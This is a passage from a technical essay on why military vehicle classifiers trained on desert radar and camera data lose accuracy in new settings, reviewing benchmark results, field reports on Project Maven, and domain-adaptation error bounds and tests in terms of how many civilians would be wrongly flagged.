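| Position of the square only | 5.2% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

With the vehicle removed, the network still named the right type 63.3% of the time, probably because it had learned to recognize the ground. Liu and colleagues seldom moved the vehicles, because moving them took time and money, so each patch of ground usually appeared with the same vehicle. A random split then put the same patches in both the training and test sets. If the network did rely on the ground, even the matched scores are too high for any purpose except naming vehicles that haven't moved. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR has the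 same flaw. When Shaya blanked the middle of each MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, the network still picked the right vehicle out of ten 73.3% of the time.

The 63.3% comes from a network that was never shown a vehicle, so it establishes only that the background holds enough information for a network to use. It does not measure how much of the ordinary score comes from the background. The last column is better evidence that ordinary networks do use the background. In new scenes, hiding it raised accuracy from 22.8% to 30.8%, and the gain appeared in all three scenes.

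Hiding the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points of accuracy lost between the old scenes and the new ones. Trees and buildings also change the radar image of the vehicle itself. About two-thirds of a typical "vehicle only" image was still ground, because the square is 80 pixels wide and the typical vehicle fits in a 45-pixel box. A tighter outline might have recovered more.

Shaya found that SARATR-X, a model trained on a wide range of radar images, relied more on the background than ConvNeXt did. Under the random split, the two models scored about the same on full images (91.3% for SARATR-X against 90.8%), but SARATR-X did better with the vehicle removed (67.5% against 63.3%). In new scenes it scored 16.8%, below ConvNeXt, whereas Liu and colleagues had found SARATR-X ahead. The ranking seems to depend on details of training, but both models performed poorly in new scenes in both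 studies.

These controls would require two more training runs for the desert classifier. If the version given images without vehicles can still separate military from civilian images, the desert error rates partly measure how well the model recognises a firing range.

### Gaps in the reference collection

Shaya also measured the cost of a new depression angle more carefully than the benchmark does, by giving every network the same amount of training data: 230 images of each vehicle type. Networks trained at a single angle averaged about 87% at that angle. They averaged 58% at an angle 15° away, 39% at 30° away and 26% at 45° away. Shaya summarises the loss as 15 to 20 points for every 15°. By these averages the first step is worse than that, at about 29 points, and the later steps cost 19 and 13. (The 87% comes from images that also helped choose the final version of each network, so it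 may be a little high.)

Spreading the same 230 images over more angles didn't help. For a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0%, training at 30° and 60° gave 71.3%, and training at 15° and 30° gave 63.9%, because half the images were taken at the less useful 15° angle. The distance from the field angle to the nearest training angle is therefore more informative than a vendor's statement that the training data "cover four angles". The result might differ with much more data at every angle, but Shaya didn't test this.

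In practice, a force will have images of some vehicles, but not others, at the angle it needs. Shaya imitated this by training networks on 30 of the 40 vehicle types at two angles and on the other ten at only one, then testing the networks on all 40 types at the angle missing from the training data for those ten.

| Angle gap | Accuracy when no type has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other 30 have them | Missing-type images given the name of one of the 30 |
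|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

Adding steep-angle images for most vehicle types made the network worse at recognizing the types left out. At the widest gap in angle, it labeled 89.5% of the images of those types as a vehicle it had seen at that angle, compared with 75% for random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the network learning to associate the look of steep images with the vehicles that had them in training. The network named the other 30 types correctly 69% to 86% of the time, so a user who tested it only on those would think it worked well at that angle.

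This partial-library effect could be dangerous in targeting, depending on which vehicles lack images from some angles. Suppose the desert developers had filmed army vehicles from several heights but civilian traffic from only one. At the other heights, a steep view would count as evidence that a vehicle was military, so the false-positive rate would rise while the miss rate looked very low. This is an extrapolation, because Shaya worked only with civilian vehicles, but a reviewer can check for the imbalance with a table of image counts by vehicle type and angle. The collection angle is always known, and Shaya suggests passing an image to an analyst when a candidate vehicle has no reference images near that angle.

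All these results come from one author, who used one main network, one radar-trained model and three runs of each experiment. The partial-library test used three pairs of angles and one way of dividing the vehicles, and accuracy on the missing types at the widest gap ranged from 2.7% to 13.1% depending on which ten were missing. Still, the code is public, and the 22.8% in new scenes falls within the 12.9% to 33.6% that Liu and colleagues found for comparable models. The direction of the effects looks reliable, but their exact sizes probably won't carry over to another radar or another set of vehicles.

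### Cameras and infrared sensors

Results on other sensors are just as uneven. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) tested detectors on thermal-image collections they hadn't trained on. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding drones without false alarms, was 0.705 on the easiest collection and 0.027 on the hardest. On another collection, 3% of detections were false when the detector had trained on that collection, and 76% when it had trained elsewhere. Like the civilian share of flags, this rate is the share of the system's detections that are wrong, so a commander would notice the difference at once. Results also depended on the direction of the move. Detectors trained on the hardest collection did fairly well on some of the easier ones, but detectors trained on greyscale collections almost completely failed on the hardest.

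*WiSE-OD* (2025) altered existing images instead of using a different collection. One of its infrared detectors scored 77.6 out of 100 on the original images and 7.9 with artificial snow added. The other versions scored between 65 and 82 on the originals and no more than 15 with the snow. Artificial snow may not resemble real snow in infrared, so these figures are better for finding a weakness than for predicting winter performance.

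Detectors that work from aerial photographs often lose accuracy when they are used in a new region. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) attributes this loss to differences in road layout, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle. Adding generated images to the training data improved a standard detection score by 4% to 23% over training on the original region alone.

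A reviewer who finds reassuring results of this sort should check which classes the detector had to tell apart. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tests publicly available models on new military images, but it counts cars, buses, tanks and army lorries as one class, "vehicle", so that models trained on civilian data can be included. A detector could therefore score perfectly on that test without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

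### What armed forces have reported

The best-known military example dates from 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the US Air Force first gave an experimental algorithm data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then gave the algorithm data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Major General Daniel Simpson said the algorithm was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

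The 90% in the title is the algorithm's own confidence in its answers, not its accuracy before the change. Simpson gave no figure for accuracy under the original conditions, so the case shows that the confidence score was badly wrong, but not how much accuracy was lost. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed together. The ATRNet-STAR results suggest that the angle is the most likely cause of the loss, but the published account doesn't give enough information to confirm it.

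Project Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of the project in 2026, told The Wire China that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, algorithms trained elsewhere couldn't recognise objects in snow, or tanks that had lost their turrets. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and recovered after the US military gathered new satellite images and had the vendors retrain the models. Manson also reports that scores fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different.

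In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the early system as not adapted to snow or to tanks. These are separate problems, because more winter images of cars wouldn't have taught the system what a tank looks like. Retraining evidently worked, but only after someone had noticed the system failing and found images to retrain it on.

The field figures can't be compared with one another. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong, which is a share of what the system flagged. The director of a Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged, which is closer to a miss rate. The same article, also carried by Air Force Times, gives no denominator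 for Maven's 60% figure.

These results are also old, and Maven, which every US combatant command now uses, has changed a good deal since. Manson's more recent reporting suggests the difficulty remains. The military has collected an enormous amount of imagery of Chinese vessels since 2023, and its algorithms can sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but she told The Wire China that accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt the tracking.

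### Conditions nobody sampled

A hold-out test covers only the conditions that were recorded. The ATRNet-STAR team flew mostly at night, in light wind and without rain. They kept the vehicles a set distance apart and couldn't label some that were too well hidden. The test scores therefore don't measure accuracy in daytime rain or in a full car park, and the results for cluttered scenes leave out some of the vehicles that a classifier would probably find hardest.

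Testers also choose how much the test conditions differ from the training data, and a small difference can look like a large one. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay et al., 2025) discusses models that were trained on simulated radar images and scored almost 95% on real ones. The simulations had used detailed knowledge of the real vehicles in the test, which a force wouldn't have about an enemy's vehicles. In a slightly less favourable test, the score fell to 66%.

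Separate tests also don't show how much accuracy is lost when several conditions change at once, as they would in the town. Measuring that requires a test that changes them together, because the separate losses can't simply be added. SARATR-X's losses from a new scene, a new direction and a new depression angle add up to more than 200 percentage points, but its accuracy was only 96 percent before any of these changes.

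More images from the same few places won't fix this, because each place is only one test of whether a classifier will work somewhere new. Suppose a vendor tests a classifier in five new scenes and it stays within the agreed error rates in all of them. If those scenes were a random sample of the places where the force might fight, the calculation used earlier for vehicles would apply to scenes. Solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 gives p = 45%, so the classifier might still fail in up to 45% of such places. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 scenes without a failure, and lowering it to 5% would take 59.

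Even 59 scenes would support the claim only if testers had chosen them at random, but testers go where they can get permission to fly and park vehicles. The town was not among the places they sampled from. However, a force may have many images of the town long before anyone can label the vehicles in them.

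## Bounding field error from unlabelled data

Suppose a drone has collected 3,000 unlabelled vehicle images from the town, and finding out who owns each vehicle would take months. The reviewer still has the 3,000 labelled desert images. Researchers have proposed several ways to use both sets to compute an upper bound on err(h, Q), the classifier's error in the town. Nearly all of them need an assumption about the town's labels that the images can't confirm, so much of the reviewer's work is to find that assumption and decide whether to believe it.

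### Two rules that fit the same data

Two possible rules for the correct labels could both give every vehicle in the open desert the label that the testers gave it, but disagree on every vehicle half hidden by trees or walls, with one calling it military and the other civilian. The desert had no half-hidden vehicles, so its labels fit both rules. The town images also fit both, because they have no labels.

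Suppose for simplicity that every vehicle in the town is half hidden. Whenever the classifier is right under one rule, it is wrong under the other. Its two error rates therefore add to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because any algorithm receives the same data under both rules.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned this argument into two theorems about three common assumptions:

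- **Covariate shift:** the same input has the same correct label in both environments.
- **Similar inputs:** the classifiers under consideration can barely tell the two environments' inputs apart.
- **Small joint error:** some single classifier does well in both environments. The joint error λ is the lowest sum of training and field error that any one classifier in the class can reach.

Similar inputs and a small λ are together enough to guarantee success, and also assuming covariate shift does not improve the guarantee. Covariate shift with only one of the two is not enough. In either case, for any algorithm and any amount of data, there is a labelling rule under which the algorithm has at least an even chance of producing a classifier that is wrong at least half the time in the field.

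Covariate shift is a weak assumption because it constrains only identical inputs, and two photographs are almost never identical. In the proof, the inputs are numbered points on a line. The training environment contains only the odd-numbered points, all with one label, and the field environment contains only the even-numbered points, all with the other label. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. The points are so finely interleaved that simple classifiers can't separate the environments, yet a classifier that fits the training data is wrong almost everywhere in the field. A vendor's claim to expect "only covariate shift" therefore doesn't by itself justify any bound on field error.

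Real labels seldom alternate like this, and the classifier may still work in the town, but the theorems mean that any guarantee needs an assumption beyond the data. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the total sample needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of that sample can be unlabelled field data, which is much cheaper.

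### Training error, divergence and joint error

The classic bound comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Write dis(h, g, P) for the share of training inputs on which classifiers h and g give different labels, and dis(h, g, Q) for the same share in the field. Let g* be the classifier with the lowest sum of errors, so that λ = err(g*, P) + err(g*, Q). The bound takes three steps:

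1. If h mislabels a town vehicle, then either h and g* disagree about it or g* mislabels it too. So err(h, Q) ≤ dis(h, g*, Q) + err(g*, Q).
2. Let D be the largest difference between field and training disagreement for any two classifiers in the class. Then dis(h, g*, Q) ≤ dis(h, g*, P) + D.
3. If h and g* disagree about a desert vehicle, one of them is wrong. So dis(h, g*, P) ≤ err(h, P) + err(g*, P).

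Substituting each line into the one before gives

err(h, Q) ≤ err(h, P) + D + λ

The training error is estimated at 2.3% from the desert test. Developers can in principle estimate 2D, which papers call the HΔH-divergence, without labels. They can't estimate λ this way, because it includes the error of g* in the town, which they can't measure without the town's labels.

The relief agency's dozen army lorries contribute to λ because they look just like the army's own lorries in the desert, so any classifier that works from the image must be wrong about one group or the other. If the army's lorries make up a larger share of vehicles in the desert than the agency's do in the town, misclassifying the agency's lorries adds less error. They are 12 of 20,000 vehicles, so λ is at least 0.06%. This adds little to the overall error, though all twelve drivers may be flagged. If relief convoys made up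 5% of the traffic, λ could be 5% or more, and nobody could tell from the unlabelled images whether the convoys belonged to the agency or the army.

The problem with D is that it is usually too large. Developers can estimate a divergence by training a model to tell desert images from town images. The better the model does, the larger the divergence, and sand is easy to tell from trees. If two classifiers in the class agree on every desert image and disagree on every town image, D is 100 percentage points and the bound is useless. A more flexible class can lower λ, because some member may fit both environments, but it can also raise D.

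The bound also needs an allowance for estimating D from a sample. With n unlabelled images from each environment, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues add

4 × √[(2d ln(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n]

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is, and δ is again the permitted chance of failure. A linear classifier that uses ten measurements has d = 11. With 3,000 images from each environment and 95% confidence, the allowance alone is 102 points. (Their own lemma seems to permit half of that, but 51 points is no more useful.)

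*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) gives a sharper bound. For each candidate rule g, Stavropoulos subtracts g's error on the desert labels from the share of town images on which h and g disagree. If S is the largest result, then err(h, Q) ≤ S + λ. A small S means that every rule that fits the desert labels well also mostly agrees with h in the town. With suitable training, this removes the training-error term, which would lower the desert classifier's bound by at most 2.3 points. The joint error remains, and Stavropoulos notes that in the worst case no method can avoid it. Divergences of this kind can also be intractable to compute, even for simple classes, which is one reason some researchers now study algorithms that may reject a whole environment instead of giving a bound.

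### Reweighting the desert images

Under covariate shift, the reviewer can estimate the error rate in the town by giving some mistakes from the desert test more weight than others. In the earlier dusk example, vehicles at dusk were four times as common in the town as in the test, so each false flag at dusk counts four times and each daytime one counts slightly less than once.

In general, the weight of an input is w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the number of times likelier it is in the field than in training. Let e(x) be the chance that the classifier is wrong on input x, which covariate shift keeps the same in both environments. Then

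err(h, Q) = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ w(x) P(x) e(x)

If no input is more than B times likelier in the field, every weight is at most B, and so

err(h, Q) ≤ B × err(h, P)

For B = 10, the desert classifier's 2.3% error rate gives a bound of 23%, and at B = 43 the bound reaches 100%. Allowing for sampling error in the desert test by using the exact upper limit of about 2.8% raises the bound for B = 10 to 28%.

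This argument requires overlap, meaning that everything in the field must have had some chance of appearing in the training data. A half-hidden vehicle had none, so its weight is infinite and no B exists. The reviewer can instead count every such vehicle as an error and apply the bound to the rest. If half-hidden vehicles make up 30% of the town's traffic and B = 10 for the rest, the error is at most 30% + 23% = 53%. If all the traffic is half hidden, this method gives no useful bound.

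Some published bounds replace λ with a term for how much the correct labels differ between the environments. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that this term is ill-defined without overlap. The training environment has no label for an input that never occurs there, so the term can take any value. A reviewer who finds a small value for this term in a vendor's file should ask how the vendor obtained it.

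Averaging the weighted mistakes gives an unbiased estimate of the field error, but often an imprecise one. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, give a margin of

B × √[ln(2/δ) / 2n]

on either side. For B = 10, 3,000 images and 95% confidence, this is 25 points, more than the whole of the 23% bound. Their second formula depends mostly on the average squared weight. If that average is 2, the margin falls to about 7 points, so a vendor who reports a reweighted error should also report the largest weight and the average squared weight.

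In practice the weights often have no upper limit. Cortes and colleagues describe training data with a standard deviation of 1 and field data with a standard deviation of 10, both centred on the same point. The few training examples far from the centre receive such large weights that they dominate all the others. In one of their simulations, the training data had 0.3 times the spread of the field data, and a classifier trained with weights still had an error near 50% after 5,000 examples. These results assume exact weights, but for images developers have to estimate them, which adds further error.

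Developers may also use the weights to retrain the classifier for the town. The impossibility paper describes two problems with the same labelled training data and unlabelled field data. All the field inputs come from a small corner of the training environment where the labels differ from those of neighbouring inputs. In the first problem, the corner's labels also hold in the field, and weighted training cuts the field error from 100% to almost zero. In the second, they are reversed, and weighted training raises the field error from zero to almost 100%. Nobody could tell from the data which problem they had. Stavropoulos adds that reweighting the training data can increase λ by any amount without any visible sign.

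### Training a critic to disagree

The divergence D is so large partly because it covers every pair of classifiers, when the reviewer has only one to judge. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, keep that classifier fixed and train a single opponent for it, which they call a critic. For any other classifier g, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

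Δ(h, g) = dis(h, g, Q) − dis(h, g, P)

or how much more often h and g disagree in the field than in training. Suppose that one rule y* gives the correct label in both environments. An error is then just a disagreement with y*, so

err(h, Q) = err(h, P) + Δ(h, y*)

exactly. Nobody knows y* in the town. But if the developers can find a critic whose discrepancy is at least as large, they can use it in place of y* and obtain an upper bound. The method works as follows:

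1. Freeze the classifier and record what it computes for each image. This can be its final scores for each label, called logits, or a larger set of internal features.
2. Train a linear critic on those numbers to agree with the classifier on desert images and disagree with it on town images. This needs no town labels, because the classifier's own answers are the reference.
3. Repeat with different starting points and settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on images held out from training.
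4. Measure the classifier's desert error and the critic's discrepancy on held-out images.

With n_P labelled training images and n_Q unlabelled field images, the theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

err(h, Q) ≤ measured training error + measured discrepancy + √[(n_P + 4n_Q) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_P n_Q)]

Suppose the best critic disagrees with the desert classifier on 1% of the desert images and 13% of the town images, a discrepancy of 12 points. With 3,000 images of each kind and 95% confidence, the square root is 5.0 points. The bound is

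2.3 + 12 + 5.0 = 19.3%

Even if more drone flights supplied unlimited town images, the last term would fall only slightly, to 4.5 points, because most of it comes from the desert sample. With 30,000 images of each kind, it would be 1.6 points.

### Whether to believe the critic

The 95% confidence level accounts only for sampling error. The bound also assumes that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg note that this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms, so a reviewer who accepts it has accepted nearly all of the conclusion.

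The argument for this assumption is that the correct labels aren't chosen to disagree with a particular classifier, whereas the critic is trained to disagree with it. If even the critic disagrees with the classifier on few inputs, a simple true rule probably would too. This argument is reasonable for satellite images of farmland but weaker in war, where an opponent may study the classifier and hide vehicles in whatever way defeats it.

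The method also needs each input to have one correct label, the same in both environments. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, derive the general form, in which the bound is 19.3% plus λ. The λ term is zero only if a single rule is correct in both environments and the class contains that rule. The relief agency's lorries break this condition, and so does the blurred outline. The outline is sometimes military and sometimes civilian, so no rule based on the image alone can always classify it correctly.

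Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method at a 99% confidence level on 11 image collections, including satellite images. For the satellite images, the classifier learned from pictures taken between 2002 and 2013 and was tested on later ones. The first two columns below give the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error. The last column gives the average gap between the true and predicted errors.

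| Method | Held, ordinary training | Held, domain-adversarial training | Average gap, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 100% | 28 points |
| Critic using final scores | 98.9% | 75% | 15 points |
| Final scores, no sampling allowance | 76% | 42% | 8 points |
| Four earlier estimation methods | 12–30% | 2–18% | 7–11 points |

The earlier methods aim for a good estimate of the error, not an upper bound, so they can fall below the true error. But they tended to underestimate it, and by more as the true error grew, so they would mislead a reviewer most when the model performed worst. The critic's bound stayed valid even when accuracy fell by 70 points.

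The failures under domain-adversarial training occur because the training removes the features the critic needs. It penalises a model for computing features that distinguish the two environments, so that the model might work equally well in both. A critic needs such features to agree with the classifier in the desert and disagree with it in the town. Without them, the measured discrepancy is small whether or not the classifier works. A vendor may describe this training as making the classifier robust, so the reviewer should ask about it before accepting a bound. Using the internal features avoided the failures in these tests but gave a looser bound.

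The 98.9% is a success rate across public image collections, not the probability that the bound holds in this town. None of the tests involved distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones.

Mishra and Liu found that the critic can also make the bound too pessimistic. Some town vehicles stand in the open and look much like desert ones. Training pushes the critic to agree with the classifier on the desert images and disagree on nearly identical town images, which makes the result unstable. Mishra and Liu therefore train a second model to tell the environments apart, and give less weight to disagreement on town images that could have come from the desert. This produced tighter bounds that remained reliable in their tests. They also assume that, where the environments overlap, the classifier is no worse in the field than in training. Unfamiliar uses of familiar vehicles, like the relief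 lorries, would violate this assumption.

### A flaw in the critic's training

A training algorithm can't maximise a count of disagreements, because the count changes in jumps and so doesn't show the algorithm how to improve. Developers therefore use a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (December 2025) that the existing surrogates can give the wrong critic when there are more than two labels, even with unlimited data and a critic of unlimited flexibility. A poor critic gives too small a discrepancy, so the bound looks tight but may lie below the true error.

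The fault affects inputs that are somewhat rarer in training than in the field. The critic should disagree on every input that is more likely in the field, because that maximises the discrepancy. But with K labels, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss favours agreement once an input is more than K/(2K − 2) times as likely in training as in the field. For ten vehicle types this threshold is 0.56, so the critic wrongly agrees on inputs that are between 0.56 and 1 times as likely in training. With two labels the threshold is 1, so no inputs are affected.

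The proposed repair replaces the disagreement loss with −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the classifier's answer. Minimising it pushes p towards zero without constraining how the critic spreads the remaining probability over the other labels. The old loss compared the score of the classifier's answer with the average score of the other labels, although the critic disagrees if even one of them scores higher.

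The old and new losses are equivalent for two labels, so this flaw doesn't affect the 19.3% figure. It could affect a classifier that names 40 vehicle types and then sorts them into military and civilian. Its developers could use the new loss, or reduce the classifier's answers to two labels before training the critic.

Marchant and colleagues, whose work Australia's defence science agency partly funded, reran the earlier experiments with both losses. Their own loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 cases. With either loss, however, the bounds failed more often than the permitted rate when that rate was small. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported no such excess, but they left domain-adversarial models out of that check, so the results may not conflict.

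The Melbourne team also altered some of the field images slightly, choosing the changes that would most widen the gap between the bound and the true error. When they had altered half the images, their loss gave the highest discrepancy in every case. This makes it the better choice against an opponent, but the highest of three estimates can still be too low, and the team cautions that the method's assumptions may not hold in such conditions. A separate approach is to decide by the worst case in a stated set of shifts, which would at least make the reviewer say which changes the bound covers.

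The critic can also serve as an alarm. If it learns to disagree with the classifier much more often on new data than on ordinary training data, the data have probably shifted in a harmful way. Marchant and colleagues tested this on heart-disease records with five levels of severity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm using their loss function scored 0.91 with ten new records and 0.98 with twenty. Detecting a harmful shift evidently takes far less data than bounding the error it causes.

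### What 19.3% means for the town's drivers

Even if every assumption holds, an overall error of at most 19.3% is compatible with any civilian share of flags in the town, from 0% to 100%. Only 100 of the town's 20,000 vehicles are military, and the bound permits 3,860 mistakes. A classifier that makes no mistakes flags no civilian vehicles. If it flags all 100 military vehicles and 3,860 civilian ones, 97% of its flags are wrong. All of its flags are wrong if it misses every military vehicle and flags 3,760 civilian ones.

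To guarantee a civilian share of at most 10%, the bound would have to permit no more than 11 mistakes in 20,000, an error rate of 0.056%. The sampling allowance alone is 90 times that. Reducing the allowance to 0.056% would take about 24 million labelled desert images and as many from the town, even if the classifier made no desert errors and the critic found no discrepancy.

When military vehicles are this rare, simply counting flags on the town images gives a better bound. Let r be the share of town vehicles that the classifier flags, and π the share that are military. Its mistakes are flagged civilians, who can't outnumber the flags, and missed military vehicles, which can't outnumber the military vehicles. So

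err(h, Q) ≤ r + π

If the classifier flags 44 of the 3,000 images, r is about 1.5% and the error is at most about 2.0%. Using an exact 95% upper limit for r raises the bound to 2.4%, an eighth of the critic's bound. The reviewer needs only a random sample of the town's traffic and an upper limit on π, so the result holds however the trees change the vehicles' appearance and whether or not the relief agency has bought lorries.

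The same count gives a lower limit on the civilian share of flags. The flags can't include more military vehicles than exist, so

c ≥ 1 − π/r

With π = 0.5% and r = 1.5%, at least two flags in three are wrong. Allowing for sampling error in r lowers this bound to about 55%, which is still enough to reject a claim that most flags will be right. The bound depends heavily on π. If 1 vehicle in 100 were military, it would fall to about a third for the same 44 flags, before allowing for sampling error.

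Counting can't provide a useful upper limit on the civilian share, because all 44 flagged vehicles might be civilian. Someone would have to identify them, but that means identifying 44 vehicles instead of 3,000. If 30 of them were civilian, the exact 95% interval for the civilian share would run from roughly 52% to 81%.

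## Making the classifier refuse unfamiliar cases

The bounds so far cover the classifier's error on every vehicle in the town, including the half-hidden ones that the desert labels don't show how to classify. Developers can give stronger guarantees if the system may abstain. Before deployment, they can run a test on unlabelled images of the town and withhold the classifier if the test fails. During use, the classifier can decline to classify individual vehicles, which a person then examines or leaves alone.

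### Refusing the whole town

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, defined a model for the test before deployment, known as TDS learning. The learner is an algorithm that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled field examples. It either rejects the field environment or accepts it and outputs a classifier. Two conditions must hold, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

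- **Soundness:** if the learner accepts, the classifier's field error is at most ε. In its simplest form, this assumes that one rule in the class labels both environments perfectly.
- **Completeness:** if the field inputs have exactly the same distribution as the training inputs, the learner accepts.

Soundness holds without any assumption about the field inputs, even if an opponent chose them. Completeness prevents the learner from achieving soundness by rejecting everything, but it applies only when the training and field environments have identical inputs. A learner can therefore meet both conditions while rejecting every environment that differs at all from training.

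Checking directly whether two environments have the same inputs can take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of measurements. TDS learners check only what matters to a particular class of rules. The main method compares moments, which are averages of products of measurements. If the measurements are a vehicle's length and brightness, the moments up to degree 2 are the average length, the average brightness, the average of each one squared, and the average of length times brightness. With d measurements, the method works as follows:

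1. Choose a polynomial degree k and a limit b on the size of the coefficients, based on the class of rules and the permitted error ε.
2. Compute every moment up to degree 2k on the town images.
3. Reject the town if any moment differs from its desert value by more than ε / (100 b² d^(4k)).
4. Otherwise, fit a polynomial of degree at most k to the desert labels by least squares, with military as +1 and civilian as −1.
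5. Accept, and label each new vehicle by the sign of the polynomial.

The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average depends only on the moments that the learner has compared. Two polynomials that nearly agree in the desert therefore nearly agree in the town. The method works for classes in which every rule lies between two polynomials that are close together, on average, in the desert. These polynomials must enclose the rule on every input, including inputs that never occurred in the desert. In the town, the correct rule is then close to the fitted polynomial.

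The tolerance in step 3 is extremely strict. With ten measurements, k = 2, b = 1 and a permitted error of 5%, there are 1,000 moments, and each must match to within 5 × 10⁻¹². An average over 3,000 images typically varies by about 2% of a standard deviation by chance, so the test would reject even a second sample from the same desert. Reducing that variation to the tolerance would take about 4 × 10²² images. A vendor who says the town "passed a moment test" has almost certainly used a looser tolerance, so the theorem doesn't cover the result.

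The theorem also covers only the polynomial classifier from step 5. If the vendor runs the test and then fields its own neural network, the guarantee doesn't apply to that network.

### Which rules the theory covers

Klivans and colleagues proved results for several simple classes. A linear rule adds up weighted measurements and compares the sum with a threshold.

| Class of rules | Assumption about training inputs | Running time |
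|---|---|---|
| Linear, with threshold zero | Single-peaked with thin tails, equal spread in every direction | Polynomial in d/ε |
| Any linear rule, λ = 0 | Bell curve in every direction (Gaussian) | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| Any linear rule | Gaussian, or independent coin tosses | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Several linear rules that must all hold, ℓ in number | Gaussian, or independent coin tosses | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision tree of size s | Independent coin tosses | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

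O and Õ hide constants, and Õ also hides logarithmic factors. In the third row, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the exponent. The assumptions about training inputs are also hard to meet with real vehicles, because features such as "long", "tall" and "has tracks" are not independent coin tosses. Long vehicles, for example, are often tall.

Linear rules with threshold zero also allow a more intuitive test. The learner finds all the rules that nearly fit the desert labels and counts the town images on which they disagree. If there are few, the choice between those rules hardly matters in the town.

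For some other classes, no efficient learner is possible. Suppose there are d yes-or-no features, and a "yes" on any of them can only move the answer towards "military". When d is large and the permitted error is at most 10%, any TDS learner for the class of all such rules needs at least 2^(0.04d) examples from one environment or the other, which is about a trillion for 1,000 features.

### Shifts that the test misses, and shifts it needn't reject

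When no rule labels both environments perfectly, the moment method's limit becomes 32λ + ε, where λ is the joint error. The relief agency's dozen lorries alone make λ at least 0.06%, which adds 1.9 percentage points to the limit. Once λ passes about 3%, the limit exceeds 100%.

A better test could reduce the factor of 32 but couldn't remove λ. Suppose a second desert has the same inputs as the first but every label is reversed. The learner receives the same data as it would without the reversal, so by completeness it must usually accept, and its classifier is then wrong almost everywhere. The relief lorries are a small version of this construction, though Klivans and colleagues call it contrived, and a test that compares images wouldn't be expected to reject them.

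The test can also reject a town where the classifier would do better than in the desert. Prior shift alone would lower the desert classifier's overall error in the town, but it would also change the average measurements, so the learner would reject. A rejection is evidence that the inputs differ, but not that the error is high.

Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) tried to make the test less strict in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*. They measured the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical environments to 1 for environments that share no inputs. Earlier learners could reject a town whose distance from the desert was far smaller than ε, but the tolerant versions accept distances up to a fixed multiple of ε. After removing outliers, they check only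 that no polynomial of the chosen degree has a much larger average square in the field than in training.

That probably wouldn't be enough for the desert classifier. It flagged 32.3% of the vehicles in the desert test and 1.5% of the town images. The distance is at least the difference between those rates, about 0.31, and a tolerance proportional to a 5% error is unlikely to be that large. The reviewer can show that the distance is large by finding any event whose frequency differs this much between the two sets. Showing that it is small is much harder, because the existing methods need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

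### Neural networks and later work

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended TDS learning to neural networks that predict a number instead of a label. They define error as the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true numbers. If the learner accepts, the field error is at most the best training error plus λ, measured the same way, plus ε. A force could again use +1 and −1 for the labels. Each prediction with the wrong sign has a squared difference of at least 1, so a field error of 0.3 would mean at most 9% of vehicles get the wrong label.

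The extension has several restrictions:

- The network must have a fixed number of layers, and its output can't jump when the input changes slightly.
- The training inputs must lie in a bounded region and behave regularly there, or have tails that fall faster than exponentially.
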